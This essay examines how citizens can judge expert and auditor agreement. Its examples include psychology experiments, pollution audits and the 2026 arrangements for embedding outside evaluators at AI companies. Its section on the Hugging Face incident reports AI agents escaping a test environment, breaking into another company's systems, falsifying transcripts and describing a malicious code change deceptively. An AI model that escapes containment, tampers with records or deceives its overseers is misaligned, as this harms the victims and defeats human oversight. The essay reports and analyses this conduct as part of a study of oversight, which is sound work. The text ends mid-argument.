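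The result can hold even if the autonomous group is less likely to agree on the truth. The two pairs of reviewers from the earlier example illustrate this:

| | Independent pair | Pair in which the second copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both report no breach when there was none | 81% | 85.5% |
| Both report no breach when there was one | 9% | 19.5% |
| Citizen's confidence after two clean reports | 90% | 81% |

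The pair with a part-time copier agrees on the truth slightly more often than the independent pair, but it also agrees on a falsehood more than twice as often. Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the chance that all its members endorse a claim by the product of their individual chances of endorsing it. With a 50% prior, this gives 1.25 for the independent pair and about 1.46 for the pair with the copier. The independent pair's score is above 1 because both its members respond to the truth.

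He requires the ratio between these scores to exceed the ratio between the pairs' chances of agreeing on the truth. Here the ratios are about 1.17 and 1.06, so the independent pair's agreement is the better evidence.

Autonomy has drawbacks, as Dellsén acknowledges. Experts who judge for themselves may agree less often and take longer to do so, and he doesn't try to say when this outweighs the benefit. A regulator with a day to decide whether to stop a dangerous training run might prefer auditors who pool their knowledge immediately. With more time, the auditors could each write down their findings before they meet, then publish them alongside their joint conclusion. Readers would benefit from the discussion and could still see what each auditor had found.

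### Whether people notice shared sources

Citizens can allow for dependence only if they notice it and see why it matters. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested this with invented news articles about Japan's economy. They recruited 240 adults in the United States through an online platform and assigned 80 to each of three groups:

- A true-consensus group read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite.
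- A false-consensus group read the same mix of articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert.
- A no-consensus group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve. Compared with the no-consensus group, average agreement was 15 points higher in the true-consensus group, which read four articles citing four experts, and 13 points higher in the false-consensus group, which read four articles citing the same expert. The 2-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

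Forgetfulness doesn't explain the result, because participants were fairly good at recognising which experts the articles had cited, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every expert correctly. But participants may have had a sensible reason for their ratings. If four journalists choose to cite the same expert, a reader might infer that the expert is especially good, much as the citizen learned something from the colleague's choice of auditor.

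Yousif and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 240 new participants, using student essays about a Swedish tax policy. The students could not verify their sources, and every essay on the favoured side contained the same six facts. True consensus raised agreement by 12 points and false consensus by 11. A third experiment, also with 240 people, used the news articles again but asked participants to identify the sources before giving their ratings. True consensus raised agreement by 14 points and false consensus by 11.

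True consensus had a slightly larger effect in all three experiments, so people may discount repeated sources a little. The experiments were too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but they suggest that any discount is much smaller than it should be, especially for the student essays.

Participants made the same mistake right after saying that a true consensus was more believable than a false one. They did better with events that people can witness directly, where they discounted reports that came from a single source.

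In a later paper, *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes found the illusion when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent of one another. When the experimenters made that independence obvious, people gave more weight to a true consensus than to a false one. Some participants in the original research may have suspected that the four experts had all relied on the same economic data. If so, treating the two kinds of consensus alike was more reasonable than it looks.

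Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton argue in *Utilizing Simple Cues to Informational Dependency* (2019) that people can use simple, familiar cues that opinions are dependent, such as learning that one person got a claim from another, but often miss more abstract cues, such as a statistical correlation between two people's opinions.

Outside the laboratory, readers often have to find the shared source themselves. Yousif and colleagues cite a study of blogs that deny climate change. It found that more than 80% relied on one person who claimed to be a polar bear expert but had never done any relevant research. Someone who read ten of these blogs could easily think ten people had looked into the matter. Reports on AI companies can create the same impression when several organisations publish findings from one set of records.

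### The August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the other, by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, was 91.

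The five organisations reported to be looking into the incident did not carry out five separate investigations. OpenAI investigated its own agents and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood worked as a single team of three people: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, who was under contract to METR. Hugging Face ran its own inquiry, which Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says had support from outside forensic specialists.

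Two of these three investigations relied mainly on OpenAI's records. Greenblatt (2026) also published a summary on Redwood's website a day after the joint report, under the same title. Readers might have seen the same findings from two organisations and taken the second account as confirmation of the first.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the evidence that OpenAI supplied. METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. METR could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. If a record was missing or false, OpenAI and METR could have reached the same wrong conclusion.

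The two reports also weren't fully independent. OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own analysis, which could explain some of their agreement. METR's team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope. METR's report therefore adds little support to OpenAI's statements about matters that only OpenAI examined, such as how well its planned fixes will work.

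But METR's team was far from a blind follower. It spent six days on site over three visits. On the first two, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July and on 5 and 6 August, it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set for the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. The team says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

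The team also tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had left out the transcripts of a large group of agents, this test would probably have exposed the gap, but not if the group's messages were missing too, because OpenAI supplied both sets of data.

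The agents themselves were another possible source of shared error. METR found that they had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. Every case it found was a small, obvious test, and it saw no sign of anything more ambitious. But it acknowledged that tampering that was skilful enough might not show up in a transcript.

Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, since many transcripts were extremely long. METR says it "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The researchers checked samples by hand but had to defer substantially to the agents.

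The AI agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

Running more copies of a model does little to correct errors they all tend to make. In one case, an agent involved in the incident proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. METR found that the AI agent analysing the case didn't make clear how deceptive this was. When the team asked another AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. A reader who counted this as a second opinion would have become more confident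 in a misleading account.

GPT-5.6 Sol also made up roughly 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. A model from another company might have made just as many mistakes, but they would probably have overlapped less with GPT-5.6 Sol's, so comparing the two analyses could have exposed some of them.

The best evidence from the case comes from points on which the investigators used different sources. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July. METR's team found that the transcripts from OpenAI also showed the agents losing access at that time. An error in OpenAI's records wouldn't normally produce a matching error in Hugging Face's, so their agreement on the date is much stronger evidence than two reports based on the same transcripts.

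Later in 2026, Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire plans to use tools that examine models' inner workings, which could reveal problems that don't appear in transcripts. If all four assessors report finding nothing wrong, readers will need to know what evidence each used and how much of it came from the same OpenAI records.

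## Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models. An unpaid assessor has less reason to please the company. But METR's team depended on OpenAI for transcripts when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could still have influenced the findings.

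An assessor has independence of interest if she neither gains nor loses from what she finds, and independence of evidence if the company doesn't control what she sees. She can have one without the other. An unpaid reviewer may see only the folder that Company X prepared for her, while an engineer on the company's payroll may be able to enter any room in its data centre.

In the earlier example, a clean report from an assessor who would catch 80% of breaches lowered the chance of a breach from 10% to about 2%. If she kept quiet about half of the breaches she noticed, for fear of losing the company's business, a clean report would lower it only to about 6%. The same would be true if she reported every breach she noticed but the company hid half of all breaches from her. With both problems, a clean report would lower the chance only to about 8%, and fixing just one of them would bring it back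 only to about 6%.

### What interests tell a novice

A citizen can understand that Company X paid the person who checked its proof without knowing any mathematics. An expert's interests are therefore among the easiest things for a novice to assess, as long as someone discloses them. Goldman argues that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person is much less credible. He adds that interests can also distort sincere people's opinions.

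His example is a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who examined published analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. In this small sample, 9 of the 24 analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations (38%) reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 1 of the 20 sponsored by drug companies (5%).

To illustrate what such a gap could mean for a reader, suppose half of all new drugs are poor value and analysts reach unfavourable conclusions at the invented rates below, which reproduce the overall figures of 38% and 5%.

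| Sponsor | Unfavourable conclusion if the drug is poor value | Unfavourable conclusion if it is good value | Chance that it is good value after a favourable conclusion | Chance that it is poor value after an unfavourable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 70% | 6% | 76% | 92% |
| Drug company | 9% | 1% | 52% | 90% |

Readers can learn almost nothing here from a favourable conclusion in a company-sponsored analysis, because the analysts would probably have reached it whether or not it was true. An unfavourable conclusion is nearly as informative as one from a nonprofit, because people who report something against their own interest are often worth believing even when their reassurances aren't.

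The real gap has other possible explanations. Companies might have paid only for analyses of drugs that they already knew were good value. In the example, honest analysts would then have reached unfavourable conclusions 6% of the time, close to the 5% that Friedberg and colleagues found. Companies might also have left unfavourable analyses unpublished. The link between sponsorship and favourable conclusions therefore does not show that sponsorship corrupted anyone.

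Comparing sponsors also works only if some experts don't share the interest in question. Goldman warns that when a whole field has the same bias, a novice will struggle to tell how much weight to give its members' agreement. Nearly all organisations that assess AI companies depend on those companies for access, which could make the organisations lenient. Many of the organisations' staff also chose the work because they believe AI is dangerous, which could make them quick to see problems. A citizen can't assume the two biases cancel out, and comparing one assessor with another won't reveal a bias that both have.

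### An experiment with pollution auditors

A better way to find out whether payment affects auditors is to change who pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues did this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors sent their readings to the state regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

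The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so no factory could pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
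- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory's emissions met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

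The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which false reports had been hiding.

The new system combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without back-checks, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still have invented readings to save work. Random assignment might have mattered more than either. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors also had a year's experience of being checked.

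A company that uses unpaid assessors has therefore removed one of the old system's problems, but it can't expect the results from Gujarat if it still chooses the assessors and nobody repeats their work. Back-checks are also harder in AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but she may need the first inspector's access to confidential records to repeat an assessment of a training run.

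### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, AI companies promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment on 12 September. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

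What an outsider can see with the access of an employee depends on which employee the company has in mind, so the phrase may be less generous than it sounds. A receptionist and a head of security are both employees, and each can see things the other can't.

Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out more precise terms in an open letter with over 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks for at least five things:

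- **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't make any payment depend on their findings.
- **Variety:** Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where their conclusions differ.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. A company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
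- **Protection:** Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- **Access:** Evaluators see what senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments can see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The first condition still allows a company to choose its evaluators and pay them a flat fee. The fee doesn't depend on what an evaluator finds, but the company's decision to rehire that evaluator might. The fourth condition partly addresses this problem, because an evaluator with secure funding can afford to lose a client.

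*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, argues that embedding evaluators in companies allows closer scrutiny under stronger security controls. It recommends starting with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns.

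In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued for giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. The problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught it. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures. For example, testing a finished model can't show whether the company monitors it everywhere its employees use it.

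A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or refute. A citizen could follow the results more easily than those of a general review, because she could see which claims the evaluators had confirmed and which they hadn't been able to check. Apollo also warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

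These proposals come partly from people who stand to benefit from them. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, and the letter's signatories included the chief executive of Transluce, another organisation that later assessed OpenAI. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, two of GovAI's authors, also signed the letter, so the documents aren't entirely independent. Still, when an organisation publishes demanding conditions, others can more easily notice if it accepts weaker ones.

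### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out what Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess. Each could receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying these could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff.

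The terms differed widely between assessors. The table combines OpenAI's announcement with the assessors' own statements and press reports.

| Assessor | Funding and other ties | Access | Interviews | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Has done joint research with OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Staff approved by OpenAI, though Apollo can ask for others | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
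| Goodfire | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, to monitor and debug training | Works with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings | Plans to publish findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Takes no payment for its risk assessments | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Discussions with staff as the assessment needs, under OpenAI's general terms | In an exercise in early 2026, companies approved which non-public information it could disclose |
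| Transluce | Takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Within the selected run, METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This makes its evidence somewhat independent, because OpenAI doesn't decide which parts of the run deserve attention. But the agreement doesn't cover other runs in this phase.

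Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains its terms in the most detail. Transluce's team will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect when a model deceives, manipulates or tries to earn rewards without doing the task properly. The team will see the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. OpenAI has to approve each team member and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

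Transluce promises to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can go to the committee directly if that process doesn't resolve them. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report.

The public will receive less, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader than the list of reasons in the Forum's letter. Assessors are embedded mainly to see non-public information, so the phrase could cover nearly everything they learn. Transluce can still tell readers if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

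The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. If the pilot finds that a model OpenAI uses only internally has deceived its operators, the committee will learn about it, but the public won't hear it from Transluce. The ban could therefore hide the risks from internal use, which are part of the reason Apollo and GovAI recommended embedding.

Apollo's terms are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims:

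- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, someone could detect the reasoning.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the logs Apollo can see don't show this, it needs OpenAI's confirmation before it can tell the public. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may never find out what the engineer said.

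Such a rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an official report could do unfair damage. But it also lets OpenAI control some of the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

The ties between OpenAI and Goodfire are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may have refused because it values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Its findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but a citizen should not count it as an outside inspection without knowing more.

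### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers said these arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

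Von Arx's main argument for interviews is that employees can tell assessors what they are missing. An assessor with a thousand documents may not know that the important one isn't among them. An employee who does know may hesitate to say so if OpenAI will learn about the conversation, even if it hasn't forbidden anyone to speak.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would examine and gave each of them different terms. It also reported that OpenAI had admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside experts would ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

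The critics have interests too. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. A reader might therefore discount the magazine's judgement that the programme isn't truly independent, but she has much less reason to doubt its report of the footnote, which anyone can look up.

The best evidence that the promise wasn't kept is Transluce's own statement that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had reason to say the opposite, since employee-level access would make it look more impressive and it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. That makes the statement more credible, just as an unfavourable conclusion is more credible in a company-sponsored drug study.

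Apollo may have been dissatisfied as well. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't say where he made the remark, so the report is weak evidence until Apollo confirms it. If he did say this, readers will need to check how many of Apollo's four claims its reports cover.

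OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

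Although nobody had settled the standards, the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted them or explained why it didn't. The company has a stronger case for moving gradually. Outsiders who could read every message and copy every file would be a security risk, and a short pilot lets both sides find problems before the access grows. Those reasons would justify starting with less access than Altman promised, but not describing it as what he promised.

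Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge that AI executives signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier promise. The accord is less demanding, so OpenAI could plausibly have met its commitments there while falling short of Altman's.

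### Other companies since the pledges

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different concern. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. The Forum's first condition would rule out an evaluator that has other significant business with the company it assesses. A citizen can see this conflict of interest without knowing anything about AI, though it doesn't show that Accenture's staff would hide a problem.

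Anthropic has also let organisations without such a partnership examine its work. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models. NPR reported that the findings alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. A company that wanted only reassuring reports would have had little reason to help with this one, so its publication is some evidence that METR could report unwelcome findings about Anthropic. It doesn't show what else METR might have wanted to publish.

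Before the September pledges, METR had tried a way of comparing several companies. In the exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, which could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. The public report let readers learn about models that companies hadn't released, which Transluce's agreement with OpenAI doesn't allow.

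In its letter, the Forum also welcomed calls by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft for embedded evaluators. A public call is easy to make and does not commit a company to particular terms. To judge whether these companies have followed through, a citizen would need to see who their evaluators are, what they can examine and what they can publish.

### Reading the terms

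A citizen can understand most of these terms without technical knowledge, and each supports a limited conclusion.

| Term | What she can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor takes no payment | The assessor has no fee to lose by reporting a breach | Whether the assessor fears losing access |
| The company chooses the assessors and approves their staff | It could have kept out people likely to find problems | Whether it did |
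| The company approves interviewees | Some employees may not feel free to speak | Whether any of them knew about a problem |
| The assessor must publish refused requests | She will be able to see some of the gaps in the evidence | What the assessor didn't know to ask for |
| The company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable | It needs another reason to remove bad news | Whether it will use confidentiality as that reason |
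| A board committee gets the full report | Someone besides the executives will see the hidden parts | Whether the committee will act |

These inferences require the terms to be public. If the terms are secret, a reader can't tell whether an assessor found no problems or wasn't allowed to report them. If an assessor is free to disclose interference and reports none, that is some evidence that there was none.

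Announcing assessments in advance helps for the same reason. Suppose Company X secretly hired ten assessors, each with an independent 80% chance of catching a breach, then published one clean report and withheld the rest. A citizen who knew it worked this way should lower her estimate of the chance of a breach only from 10% to about 9%, because at least one of the ten would probably have missed a real breach. OpenAI named its four assessors before Transluce's pilot began, so readers can count the reports and ask about any that are missing.

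A missing report can be strong evidence of a breach. Suppose Company X announces a single assessment with a fixed publication date, and would block any report of a breach. Suppose also that one clean report in ten fails to appear for harmless reasons. If the date passes without a report, the chance of a breach rises from 10% to about 48%. A citizen who had never heard of the assessment would have no reason to change her mind.

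Silence about OpenAI's internal-only models will tell readers of Transluce's report nothing at all, because the agreement requires it whatever the team finds.

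## What open disagreement among experts tells a novice

Suppose four of Company X's assessors report no breach and a fifth says the company probably broke the limit. These reports could deserve more trust than five matching ones would if the fifth assessor had the same doubts but her colleagues persuaded her to keep quiet. Many readers would still trust all five assessors less because of the disagreement.

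Experts sometimes hide their disagreements. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, describes a 1956 report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, which leading geneticists wrote for the US National Academy of Sciences. They presented it as a consensus, although they disagreed widely about how much radiation was safe. John Beatty found that they feared physicists would claim authority over the subject if geneticists looked divided. They also doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

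### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller uses "consensus" to mean very wide agreement, not necessarily complete agreement. There is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, for example, even though a few scientists deny it. He also argues that a group can hold a position that some members don't believe, because those members have agreed only to let it stand as the group's view and to defend it when they speak for the group. A signature on a joint statement therefore doesn't show that the signer believes it.

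Miller thinks outsiders can infer that a consensus rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese near a small hole makes the same kind of inference about a mouse. Other explanations for a consensus are that the experts were lucky, that something misled them all, or that they wanted to present a united front. Miller proposes three conditions that together make these explanations less likely, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

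- Social calibration: the experts mean the same thing by their claim and share standards of evidence. Delegates at a 1994 United Nations conference on population agreed on a text partly because everyone could interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" differently, so their agreement fails this condition.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
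- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in their backgrounds, interests and sources of funding.

To show why the third condition is necessary, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by both studies of patients and chemical studies of smoke. Tobacco companies then turn out to have helped fund all the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the funding may now explain the agreement better than knowledge does.

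The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that a large group is unlikely to agree on a falsehood if its members share no bias or interest. Miller replies that different biases can lead people to the same conclusion. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, most experts thought that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, though a few blamed bacteria. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from antacids that patients had to keep taking. In 1984, Barry Marshall challenged the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics.

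An ulcer patient in 1970 would have struggled to apply Miller's second condition, because she could notice that experts were ignoring contrary evidence only if she had heard of it, probably from a dissenter. Company X's readers have the same problem. They may be able to find out who paid the assessors and what "breach" means, but if an assessor leaves a worrying record out of the joint report, the remaining evidence will appear to agree.

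### How dissent can support the majority

In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), Dellsén argues that disagreement about one question can make experts more credible on another. Climate scientists at the time disagreed about whether global warming had paused, but nearly all agreed that humans were contributing to it. Dellsén thinks the disagreement, which sceptics cited against the consensus, was a reason to trust it, because scientists who merely followed one another would probably have agreed about the pause too.

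His argument works only if experts are more likely to disagree about related questions when their consensus is justified than when it isn't. Suppose a citizen thinks a consensus is equally likely to be justified or unjustified. If experts disagree about related questions in 60% of the justified cases and 20% of the unjustified ones, learning that they disagree raises her confidence in the consensus from 50% to 75%. If the two rates were equal, her confidence would stay at 50%.

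One objection is that perfectly rational experts with the same evidence would agree, so disagreement shows they aren't rational. Dellsén replies that experts often have different evidence and background beliefs. Even if some of them are irrational, the rational ones have joined the consensus too.

Experts might also be free to argue about some questions but not others. Dellsén considers this explanation less plausible because it requires a special reason for conformity on one question. That is a fair objection when the reason is speculative, but sometimes the reason is written into a contract. If Company X lets its assessors criticise its software freely but must approve anything they publish about its training run, their arguments about the software are little evidence that they could disagree about the run.

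Dellsén's later *Consensus versus Unanimity* defends the bolder claim that some dissent about a theory can strengthen the case for it. He imagines 100 experts, at least 51 of whom accept a theory. There is a 1% chance that nearly all the others follow the majority. Otherwise, each of them decides independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Given some further assumptions about how often followers reach each level of agreement, 95 acceptances support the theory more strongly than 100 do. Unanimity supports it only about as strongly as 86 acceptances do, because 49 independent experts would all accept even a true theory less than 1% of the time.

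Unanimity is less suspicious when there are only five assessors. Suppose, as before, that each independently reports no breach 90% of the time if there was none and 30% of the time if there was one. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the company has pressured all five to report no breach whatever they find. A citizen who starts 50% confident that there was no breach should be 86% confident after five clean reports, but 92% confident if one of the five reports a breach. If the chance of such pressure is only 1%, she should be 98% confident after five clean reports, and still 92% confident if one of the five reports a breach.

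The dissent strengthens the majority's case here only because false alarms are fairly common. If each assessor wrongly reported a breach 1% of the time, four clean reports and one dissent would leave the citizen only 63% confident in the majority's verdict. A scientist who rejects a theory may have weighed the same evidence differently, but an auditor who reports a breach may have checked something the other four did not.

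### Publishing the minority's view

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that a lack of unanimity is not a good reason to doubt a group of scientists. They think that demanding unanimity damages the scientists' discussions and their openness with the public. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and deliberation is better when it includes a minority that the others can't dismiss.

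They propose "deliberative acceptance", in which members jointly accept a position but report accurately how far they agree. Company X's fifth assessor could accept "no breach" as the group's conclusion on condition that the report included her doubts. But a novice can't watch the deliberation, so a published dissent shows her that someone disagreed, but not that the majority took the dissenter seriously.

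Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that groups without a consensus should publish a minority report alongside the majority's. In her example, the scientists who wrote a major United Nations climate assessment couldn't agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so they left that contribution out. Sea levels then rose well above their projections. A minority report could have warned readers that some of the scientists expected a larger rise.

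Dang compares this with the US Supreme Court, whose judges can publish dissents or write separately when they agree with a ruling for different reasons. A US health agency adopted a similar model for its expert panels, which produced more than 160 consensus reports but only three minority reports between 1977 and 2013. The panels may have agreed nearly every time, or members may have found dissent too much trouble. Still, a unanimous report is better evidence when members had a real opportunity to dissent.

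Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific disagreement reduces public support for environmental policy. This gives experts a motive to hide their disagreements, but it doesn't show that readers judge the evidence better without knowing about them.

### Dissent on demand

Companies can take advantage of people's respect for dissent. The tobacco industry promoted scientists who questioned the dangers of smoking, and opponents of climate policy later used the same strategy. Dellsén argues that a few such scientists should make a large consensus more credible. This is doubtful if an industry can always find and pay three doubters in a hundred. Those three would then be no evidence against the consensus view, but they also wouldn't show that the other 97 had made up their own minds.

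In 2015, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed that dissent harms the progress of science if it meets four conditions. Suppose outside testers conclude that Company X's model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company publishes a study disputing this.

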